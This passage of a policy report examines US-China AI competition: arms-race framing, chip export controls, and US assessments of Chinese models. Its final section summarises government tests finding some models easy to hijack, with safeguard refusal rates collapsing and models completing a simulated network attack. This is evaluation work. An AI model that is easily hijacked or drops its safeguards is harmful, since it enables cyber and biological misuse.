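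US-China competition in AI therefore fits the definition of an arms race fairly well on rivalry and mutual fear, but badly on military spending. "Technology competition with a growing military part" is more accurate, though clumsier.

### A general technology

A month after the commission's interim report, Pascal and Hwang (2019) made a prominent objection in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, arguing that AI is not a strategic weapon. Machine learning is a bundle of statistical methods that can recognise objects in photographs or compose symphonies, so they found it unclear what "winning" in AI would mean for a country. They compared the alarm to American fears of Japan's economy in the 1980s, which they considered a sign of insecurity at home.

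The commissioners agreed with part of this. They too called AI a general purpose technology, and compared their task to that of Americans in the late 19th century trying to foresee how electricity would affect war. Pascal and Hwang accepted that the United States should outpace its rivals in military and intelligence uses of AI. They mainly feared that describing AI as a race would let those uses dominate AI policy and make it harder to share data and software for problems such as pandemics.

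A general-purpose technology can still be part of an arms race. Aircraft carry passengers, but countries have also raced to build bombers. Pascal and Hwang also expected AI to improve existing weapons and battlefield awareness only incrementally for the foreseeable future. By March 2026, however, US intelligence agencies were warning that AI had already influenced targeting in recent conflicts, according to The Cipher Brief. The same article supports Pascal and Hwang on another point, that armed forces take years to absorb AI, so a lead of a few months in the best commercial models means little on a battlefield.

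### Speed over safety

Scharre's objection would hold even if AI were mainly a weapon. In *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019), he argued that the real danger for any country is that the perception of a race will lead everyone to rush unsafe systems into use, rather than falling behind. A country could then suffer as much from its own malfunctioning software as from its rival's.

A small model shows how perception can do this. Suppose two armed forces have the same new targeting software, and each can test it fully or rush it into service. A side gains 3 points for getting ahead, loses 10 for falling behind, and loses 4 for rushing because of the expected accidents. The table shows one side's results.

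| One side's choice | If the rival tests | If the rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Test fully | 0 | −10 |
| Rush | −1 | −4 |

If each side is sure that the other will test, both test and neither loses anything. But once a side sees more than a one-in-seven chance that its rival is rushing, it does better on average by rushing too. If a side loses 5 points by falling behind instead of 10, the threshold rises to one in two. Exaggerating either the rival's haste or the harm of falling behind can therefore lead a cautious government to rush, even when the other government is just as cautious.

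The numbers are invented, and the argument would be weaker if accidents did so much harm that rushing left a country worse off whatever its rival did. It would also be weaker if good testing took little time, because there would be less to gain by skipping it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who co-wrote the foreword to the IST survey, set up the Pentagon's first central AI office and sees no inherent conflict between speed and proper testing. The commission went further in 2019 and wrote of an ethical imperative to field safe systems faster, which might spare civilians. But it also warned of the danger that some countries would lower their safety standards and adopt systems that weren't ready.

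### Several contests under one name

Chan and Edelman object that "race" oversimplifies the relationship. Both expect the United States to keep its lead in inventing new kinds of model, and Chan expects the same in business software and AI agents. Chan expects faster Chinese progress in robots, drones and self-driving vehicles, because China has the largest supply chain for their parts and the most factories to try them in. China also has more spare electricity. Edelman recalled that the United States built 5G mobile networks on a large scale, but its security officials despaired at relying on hardware made elsewhere. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* also treats industrial robots and the world's AI infrastructure as separate races.

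A country can win one of these contests while losing another, so the question of who is ahead has no single answer. This weakens the case for policies that treat a lead in the largest models as the only one that matters. Each contest may still be important, and Chan himself wants the United States to keep its lead in some narrow fields, such as cyber capabilities.

The slogan also helps justify domestic policy. Ryan Hass, who hosted the podcast, observed that the Trump administration often invokes the race to explain its drive for more energy production and less regulation of AI companies. Edelman called the race more of an after-the-fact rationalisation for American policy than its main motive. He thought the idea was more deeply built into Chinese policy, where racing is a political and economic imperative. Robert Dees, a retired major general, used the phrase in the headline of an April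 2026 commentary, *A retired general's warning*, to make an argument about what the Pentagon should buy. He wrote that America can't fight the AI arms race on technology it doesn't control (Dees, 2026).

### The bomber and missile gaps

Critics of the arms race claim often cite the 1950s, when Washington twice believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in nuclear forces. The first scare was over bombers and grew after a 1955 Moscow air show at which the same aircraft apparently flew past more than once. The second was over intercontinental missiles and followed the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957. In his last State of the Union message, in January 1961, President Eisenhower said the bomber gap "was always a fiction" and that the missile gap looked like another, as the history site Weapons and Warfare recounts. Later that year, an intelligence estimate found that the Soviet Union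 had four intercontinental missiles, at a time when the United States had about forty.

American analysts overestimated the Soviet missile force partly because they knew little about Soviet factories and filled the gaps with what the American economy could have done. According to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), this reasoning led to forecasts of 500 Soviet missiles a year, although Soviet leaders had decided that about 200 in total would deter an attack. James Schlesinger, a RAND analyst who later became defence secretary, blamed the overestimates on a "Pearl Harbor complex", a national dread of being surprised again, as the National Institute for Public Policy (2024) describes.

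CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* reports that even before the bomber scare, worst-case estimates usually placed the danger eighteen months to two years ahead, and the date moved later as time passed. Warnings about Chinese AI have used the same date, 2030, since 2017 because it is China's own target.

The Bulletin argues that America's rush to close a perceived missile gap with the Soviet Union hastened the time when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. It also cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily and so tempt others into expensive attempts to match it. Her argument is a good reason to doubt a PLA video of a drone swarm. It applies much less to Chinese open-weight models, because American analysts can download and test them, which they could not do with Soviet missiles.

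The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) argued that the overestimate behind the missile gap was a brief exception. He found that for a much longer period American analysts systematically underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would deploy, while a myth took hold that they always overestimated. If he was right, the Cold War is a warning against both kinds of error, and anyone who cites only the missile gap is choosing the example that favors restraint.

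In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)* (2023), Shanahan gave the Senate a similar warning about estimates of China. He wrote that exaggerated claims about AI and confusion over what other armed forces have achieved feed mutual suspicion, which may lead both countries to field untested systems. This mechanism is close to that of the 1950s bomber gap, though the testimony doesn't make the comparison. Shanahan rejected the idea that the United States had lost a race to China and thought the PLA was having similar trouble getting AI into wide use. He still asked for much more money for military AI and wrote that the country must not slow down. In July 2025 he challenged the "arms race" story again on a podcast, according to CNAS's *Scaling Laws* (2025).

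### Officials who act as if they are racing

The best reply to the critics is that leaders can start a race by believing in one. Shanahan testified that leaders in both countries were convinced the other side was rapidly developing military AI. Edelman agreed that some people on each side see a race and act on it. Scharre's argument depends on this perception, since it causes the haste he fears.

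The Pentagon's AI strategy is the clearest American example. Secretary Pete Hegseth signed it on 9 January 2026 for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. It uses the phrase "AI arms race" and describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future in which "speed wins". Hegseth also directs the department to treat delay as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment", which means he accepts some risk that AI systems won't do what people intend.

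The department must be able to field the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Seven "pace-setting projects" cover drone swarms, AI agents for managing battles and planning strikes, simulations, and chatbots for three million staff, among other things. Their leaders report progress every month. Hegseth lists testing and certification rules among the possible "blockers" to remove, and a board that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by law. Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

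This is close to what Scharre warned of in 2019, though the strategy doesn't abolish testing and is not itself evidence that an unsafe system has been deployed. The strategy is mixed evidence of an arms race. The published text never names China or estimates what any rival has deployed, although a classified annex may do so. Hegseth also writes that the United States already leads in military AI, so the orders are an attempt to extend that lead. The Cipher Brief found that the budget did not match the announcement.

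The commission reported in 2019 that the PLA had made building AI into warfare, which it calls "intelligentization", a new imperative of modernisation. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (CNAS, February 2019), Gregory Allen reported that Chinese officials were worried about an arms race in military AI and had begun to raise the issue at diplomatic meetings. Some feared that governments would use force more readily if machines replaced soldiers.

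China's public position has changed little since. In a paper for a United Nations weapons meeting in December 2021, Beijing urged the major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published a plan titled *Winning the Race*, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

These statements could reflect real fear of a race, a trailing country's interest in having the leader slow down, or both. They come from diplomats and senior politicians, but the PLA decides which systems to test and when to field them.

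## US controls on chip exports since 2022

Washington has tried to stay ahead of China in AI mainly by limiting the chips that Chinese companies can buy. It does this through export controls, which forbid the sale of listed goods abroad or require a licence for it. Since October 2022, two administrations have tightened, loosened and retightened these controls. Analysts still disagree about whether they have held China back or helped it build a rival industry.

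### Why chips

An AI laboratory needs data, skilled people, software and compute. A government can do little to keep the first three inside its borders, because researchers publish their methods and anyone can copy a file. Compute requires chips, which are physical goods that officials can count and stop at customs. The supply of these chips also depends on very few companies, all in the United States or in places friendly to it. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits.

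AI labs need chips to train a model and to run it each time a customer uses it. A country short of chips therefore has trouble both building AI and using it.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the best-known argument for the controls in September 2022. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead in chips, as the United States had been content to do, was no longer enough. In technologies so basic to everything else, the country should "maintain as large a lead as possible", as Ryan Hass quotes him in the Brookings essays. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office, gave a narrower official reason, describing the rules as restricting China's ability to buy or make chips critical for military advantage. That reason could justify a much shorter list of controlled technologies than Sullivan's aim, which covers nearly all advanced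 computing.

Anthropic argued for the controls in a 2026 paper on what the balance between the two countries could be in 2028. The company competes with Chinese laboratories, so it gains if they are short of chips. It also employs Tarun Chhabra, one of the officials behind the 2022 rules.

### The rules in order

The rules mainly measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of trillions of operations the chip performs per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800.

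| In force | What changed | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First China-wide licence requirement for AI chips | TPP of 4,800 or more, and links to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more |
| November 2023 | Link speed no longer matters | TPP of 4,800 or more, or 1,600 or more if packed densely enough on the chip |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines | Memory moving over 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre |
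| January 2026 | Case-by-case review replaces presumed refusal for some chips | TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second |
| November 2026 | Licence needed to supply large data centres that serve Chinese companies | Over 12 million TPP in one data centre or linked group |

Nvidia used each published limit to design chips it could still sell to China. It responded to the first rule with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing power of its banned chips but had slower links between chips. The bureau extended its controls to both in the rules it released on 17 October 2023. The chip rule took effect on 16 November and kept the China-wide licence requirement, according to the National Law Review. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 was just below a lower licensing threshold of 2,400. The H20 was weak at training but had fast memory, which is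 very important for running models.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on parts and machines that China needs to make its own AI chips. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes these controls, which cover chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. The bureau issued two more rules in January 2025. After TSMC-made chips turned up in Huawei processors, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave chip factories new procedures for checking their customers. The other rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

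The Trump administration changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, which stopped sales. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 in return for a 25% fee, as JD Supra recounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect on 15 January. The buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, said in the bureau's announcement that such sales would "strengthen the American technology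 ecosystem". The H200 has more than three times the total processing performance that triggered the 2022 controls, so the administration was allowing sales of a chip that its predecessor had considered too dangerous to export.

### Beijing turns down the H200

Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing controlled imports. Deliveries were still negligible in July 2026 (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James 2026) reports that each company's US allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, and that most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

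By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter ending on 25 October, then stopped shipping without explaining why. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that would buy about 80,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the 600,000 as sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

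### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. On 16 November 2026, as Trump left for Asia to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department filed a rule against this. It took effect on 19 November, the day the two presidents were due to meet.

Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s) to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that share work across a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and those already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers likely transit points for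 smuggling. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A Council on Foreign Relations fellow said this had never happened before with one of the bureau's rules (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The Commerce Department was under pressure after reports that it had ignored smuggling (The Straits Times, 2026, *US to curb China’s access to AI chips*). *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation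 Room that month. The rule therefore came partly from a dispute inside the administration, and its timing is weak evidence that anything new had been discovered about China.

Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) reports that Beijing called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it harmed Chinese companies and disrupted supply chains. Beijing made Chinese companies keep most of their H200s abroad, but Washington now requires a licence to supply the large foreign data centres where the companies would use those chips.

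### How much compute each country has

Nobody has a full count of either country's AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset, and China 15%. The dataset covered only 10–20% of the world total, and Chinese companies have reason to hide what they own.

Spending also differs widely between American and Chinese companies. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year, mostly on data centres. This is an average of more than $160 billion each. Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI companies, planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years, or about $18 billion a year. The controls explain only part of this difference, because Chinese companies also have less money.

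Chinese chipmakers are growing quickly. Huawei expected to make 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and Cambricon planned 500,000 AI chips. Chinese chips took 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, about half of them from Huawei. Before 2023, Nvidia alone held over 90%. Market share is a poor measure of progress in this case, because local companies gain share when a government bans the leading product, even if their own chips have not improved.

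Chinese AI chips are still well behind American ones. In the Brookings essays, Elham Tabassi put Huawei's chips at about 60% of the performance of the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022 and has since replaced. Huawei makes up some of the difference by wiring hundreds of chips into one system, which uses more electricity than an American system of similar performance. According to Chan, the main obstacle is manufacturing. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories print fine circuits by passing each wafer repeatedly through older equipment, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. A Shenzhen laboratory has built a prototype EUV machine, but commercial use is probably years away.

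The 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong would provide about 80% as much computing power as all the chips Huawei and Cambricon planned to make in 2026. This rough estimate assumes that each of the two companies' 1.25 million chips is worth 60% of an H100, for a total of 750,000 H100s. It counts each H200 as one H100 because the two have about the same processing power, though the H200 has more memory. The share would be lower if the newer Huawei chip performs better than assumed. Even so, Beijing's decision to hold back so many H200s suggests that it was not desperate for compute in the short term.

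### Smuggling and shortage

Some restricted chips reach China anyway. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that China has received more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, that is 750,000 to one million chips. This is roughly equal to a full year of Huawei's planned production, or to the capacity of one or two of the largest American data centres, and would be a serious failure of enforcement. Since 2024, US officials have been investigating the Singapore company Megaspeed, a big buyer of Nvidia chips, on suspicion of passing them to China.

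High black-market prices suggest that smugglers can supply some chips, but not enough to meet demand. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had jumped to $2.8 million by November 2026. Nvidia had also begun requiring its cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese.

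Chinese developers complain of the same shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference that serving customers used up most of the team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Executives whose models are behind have a motive to blame their equipment. But these statements are more believable because they contradict Beijing's message that China can manage without American chips.

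### Training and everyday use

Lin's complaint shows why a shortage hurts training much more than it hurts customers. Suppose an American laboratory has 100,000 chips and a Chinese one has 25,000 of the same kind, and each needs 20,000 to serve its customers. That leaves 80,000 chips for training in America and 5,000 in China, so the American laboratory has four times as many chips overall but sixteen times as many for training. A model that takes the American laboratory 50 days to train would take the Chinese one 800. The Chinese laboratory's customers notice nothing at first, because the old model runs as well as before.

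If Chinese engineers halve the computing needed both to serve customers and to train the model, customers use 10,000 chips, leaving 15,000 for training. The training run then needs 2 million chip-days and takes 133 days, about a sixth of the earlier time. Chan says this kind of saving is much more central to research in China than in America, largely out of necessity. But American laboratories can use the same methods once someone publishes them, and would then finish the run in about 22 days.

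Rising demand puts the smaller laboratory at a disadvantage. If customers use the original, less efficient models 25% more, the Chinese company needs all 25,000 of its chips to serve them and has none left for training, while its American rival still has 75,000.

The example wrongly treats all chips as interchangeable. A large training run needs thousands of good chips linked closely together, but a company can answer customers' questions on weaker chips spread across many places. Chinese laboratories can therefore use Huawei chips for everyday work and save their Nvidia chips for training. On the Brookings podcast, Chan said Chinese chips would probably be good enough to run models, including AI agents that work for hours at a time.

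The November 2026 rule also restricts training models more than running them. A foreign data centre with 700 H200s needs no licence under the remote-access limit. It is far too small to train a leading model, but it can serve many customers. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to respond by training their models in China and running them abroad.

### Did the controls create a rival?

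Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, argues that the controls are based on a power over China's progress that Washington does not have. In the Brookings essays, Hass writes that they have not throttled China and may have had the opposite effect, by making its companies less dependent on American products and starting a national campaign for self-reliance. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, cites DeepSeek's success under the restrictions as a warning that they can achieve little. Sisson argues that new rules would have less effect than the first ones because China has already adjusted. She would prefer that Washington invest at home and talk to Beijing about military AI.

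The usual reply is that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. Chan's history supports this. China founded its two largest chip manufacturers in the 1990s and in 2000, and in 2014 it set a goal of leading every major part of the industry by 2030. Hass accepts the point but says that the campaign became larger and faster after October 2022. Chan agrees that American policy sped it up, but attributes this to two shocks. The first came during Trump's first term, when Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC and kept EUV machines out of China, and the second was the Biden controls. Critics who blame only the 2022 rules therefore overlook the earlier restrictions.

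Hass also argues that the controls gave up a way to deter an attack on Taiwan. If Chinese companies still depended on American chips, a US president could threaten to cut them off in response to an attack, and Beijing would have to weigh that loss before going to war. Washington has already cut off the best chips in peacetime, so it can no longer threaten to withhold them.

This is a reasonable argument, but to keep the threat, the United States would have had to sell China advanced chips for years, and some of them would probably have helped the PLA prepare for the war that the threat was meant to prevent. The threat also works only if Beijing lets its companies become dependent on American chips. When Washington offered the H200 in 2026, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. Hass could answer that Beijing did this because of the controls, but the limits would also make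 sense if Beijing had always planned to become self-reliant, so they do not settle the argument.

Chan, whose view falls between the two sides, thinks the controls slow Chinese AI now but may strengthen China's chip industry later. Chan told the committee to keep the controls, both to deny technology to the Chinese military and to keep an edge in the best models, but to put most of the government's effort into American AI itself. This trade-off makes the policy hard to judge, since a few years of delay could be worth a stronger competitor later if those years matter enough. Chan doubts that China will fully catch up in chips, and compares it to a fast train chasing a bullet train.

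### Which claims were overstated

Supporters of the controls exaggerated if they promised that a chip shortage would stop China from building strong models. Four years after the first rules, the Commerce Department estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was only about eight months behind US models. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but nobody can measure by how much. If SemiAnalysis is even roughly right about smuggling, officials also overestimated how well they could enforce the rules.

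The case for selling the H200 has also weakened. Kessler expected the sales to strengthen America's position, and Nvidia's supporters hoped they would keep Chinese developers dependent on its products. But Beijing let in only a small share of the chips, and Nvidia stopped shipping them within a year of Trump's announcement.

The evidence so far does not show that the controls failed or backfired. Chinese laboratories say they are short of compute, buyers pay black-market prices for it, and Huawei still cannot match a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. Restrictions on chipmaking machines are a large part of the reason, though they get less attention than the arguments over Nvidia. Chinese manufacturers aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold by 2027 or 2028. If they succeed, and the new chips are good enough for training as well as everyday use, Hass's warning will look much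 stronger.

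## How US analysts assess Chinese AI models

Chinese companies have kept releasing strong models despite their shortage of chips. American analysts disagree about how far these models trail the best American ones, and some now think the size of the gap matters less than what the models can do.

### The reaction to R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Like OpenAI's o1, which had first appeared a few months earlier, R1 works through a problem in writing before answering. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored about the same as o1 in mathematics and programming. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, after investors heard that a Chinese company had matched the American leaders for under $6 million.

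That figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model R1 was built on. It covered only the chip time used to train V3, which was 2.788 million hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It excluded salaries and, as DeepSeek stated, earlier research and experiments. People who compared it with an American company's whole research budget greatly exaggerated the saving.

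The claim about R1's ability proved more accurate, but it did not mean that China had caught up. In September 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. CNAS reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's to reach a similar level. American companies had released cheaper models by then, so the comparison does not show that R1 was expensive when it came out.

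Daniel Remler, who worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department before joining CNAS, writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that the US government's CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release. He says the results then went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them.

### How many months behind?

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones depend heavily on the choice of test. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro put it level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested the same model in April and put it about eight months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and two of them used non-public questions that developers were unlikely to have trained on. One of these, PortBench, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 Pro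 scored 44% on it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Their scores were much closer on a public set of graduate-level science questions, at 90% and 96%.

CAISI combines its test results using a method from school examinations. The method gives each model an ability score and each question a difficulty score, and the difference between the two determines the chance of a correct answer. Each extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of answering any question correctly are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). If V4 Pro answers a hard question correctly half the time, GPT-5.5 should do so 93% of the time, a lead of 43 percentage points. On an easy question that V4 Pro gets right 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 99%, a lead of only nine points.

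Percentage estimates of the gap between US and Chinese models can be misleading. As models improve, their scores on older tests bunch together near 100%, so the percentage can shrink even if the Chinese models remain just as many months behind. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%.

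Estimates of the lag in months vary less. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it performed like an American model six months older overall, and like one four months older at hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The research group Epoch AI put a later Z.ai model six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

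Press estimates of the gap with US models are more erratic. In July 2026, Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot, could cut the gap to weeks. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) found in *Import AI 465* that Kimi K3's test scores were exceptionally strong but the model was somewhat brittle.

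The estimated gap between American and Chinese models can depend as much on how analysts define it as on which test they use. Suppose American models score 100 in January, 110 in July and 130 in December, when a Chinese model scores 108. The gap is 11 months if measured from the best American model that the Chinese one has overtaken, but five months if measured from the oldest one still ahead. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend line through the scores, which here would give a figure between the two. But a trend line can hide a sudden jump, so it may understate the progress of a model like Kimi K3.

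The estimated gap can exceed a year if it is measured from when an American laboratory first had the capability. If the January model in this example was ready four months before its release, the 11-month gap becomes 15 months. CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro compares only publicly released models. CNAS puts the gap over the past two years at roughly three to twelve months. It also quotes Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie as saying in early 2026 that the gap might be widening.

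### *Red Lines*

In *Red Lines*, which CNAS published on 12 June 2026, Remler asks what Chinese models can already do to harm the United States. Remler argues that rankings make policymakers complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. A Chinese model that could carry out a cyberattack by itself would be dangerous even if an American model could do it better.

*Red Lines* describes two routes to harm. On the first, the Chinese state uses the models directly. On the second, the models spread around the world, where other people misuse them or come to depend on them. Remler applies both routes to three fields:

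| Field | Direct use by the state | Worldwide spread |
|---|---|---|
| Physical force | Better weapons, command networks and cyber operations | Hostile states or terrorists use open models for cyber or biological attacks |
| Beliefs | Surveillance, censorship and influence campaigns | Models repeat the party's views and create openings for spies |
| Industry and technology | Stronger factories and less need for foreign technology | Foreign users become dependent, which gives Beijing leverage |

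Remler connects the first route to Chinese law. A 2017 law requires every organisation to help the intelligence services, and a 2021 rule requires companies to report software flaws to the government before making them public. The second route can cause harm without any decision by the Chinese government. A ministry in a developing country might train a free Chinese model on its own records, build its procedures around the model and teach staff to use it. Switching to another supplier could then take years.

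Remler assessed seven developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. Remler chose them based on how well their models reason, how useful the models are in real work, and how much compute and technical skill went into them. The assessment drew on public test scores, developers' documents, threat reports, accounts of how people use the models, and consultations with dozens of experts.

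Remler judges Chinese models good enough for some intelligence analysis and planning, but not for wider military use, because they need too much power to run on most weapons and perform poorly under jamming. Beihang University, which does research for the PLA, has filed patents for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms make decisions, but the patents do not show that the PLA has such a swarm.

R1 scored 38.6% on a test of practical virology questions, compared with 22.6% for human experts. Safeguards were erratic. On one test of harmful biological questions, the refusal rate of Tencent's models fell from 98% to 6% in later releases, and that of ByteDance's models fell from 96% to 7%. Refusal rates recovered after public tests exposed the drop.

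*Red Lines* has several weak points. Its summary lists Baidu instead of ByteDance among the seven developers. It first says that leading Chinese models solve about half the tasks on a software test, but later cites the same scores as evidence that they can handle three-quarters. It concludes that Chinese developers have done nothing about biological risks, although it reports that some models from late 2025 refuse most harmful biological questions. Much of its evidence concerns R1, which was 17 months old when the paper was published.

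Remler does not estimate how likely any of the harms are, which is a bigger limitation. The test results measure capability, which is only one part of a threat. Remler acknowledges that existing tests do not measure danger well, and wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release.

### A steady gap and a growing danger

A simulated cyberattack designed by UK AISI illustrates Remler's main argument. The 32-step attack on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, The Decoder reported. Mythos was a closed model, so Anthropic could monitor its users and cut them off.

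Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. It was clearly behind the best American models, reaching step 17 on average compared with their 28.5. But Moonshot published the model's weights on 27 July, which let anyone download an ability that had first appeared in a closely controlled American model less than four months earlier.

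The lag was similar for other hacking abilities in 2026:

| Ability | First closed model | Comparable open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking exercises at the level of Opus 4.6 | February | June (GLM-5.2) | 4 months |
| Completing the 32-step attack at least once | April | July (Kimi K3) | 3–4 months |
| Attacks on three new networks at the level of Mythos 5 | June | November (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 5 months |

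The last row comes from UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), which concluded that the gap had broadly held while open models had become better at hacking. Looking only at the gap would have missed that anyone could now download a much more dangerous model.

These exercises are easier than real attacks. The 32-step one has no defenders responding to the attacker, sets off no alarms and was designed to be solvable. The gap still matters, because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before similar abilities become freely available. A twelve-month lead would give them much more time than a four-month one, so a security official needs to know both the size of the gap and how capable the models are in absolute terms.

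### What government testers found

CAISI published five reports on Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026, one of them with its British counterpart. The last two came out after officials had reportedly told CAISI to pause publication.

| Model | Published | Performance | Security, censorship or safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 and later models | September 2025 | Behind American models | Much easier to hijack, with growing censorship |
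| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Best Chinese model yet, but behind American leaders | Repeated party positions in about 25% of answers |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind | Main findings cover only ability and cost |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to an American model from December 2025 | Hard to hijack, with weak biological safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Well behind at hacking | Did not block hacking tasks |

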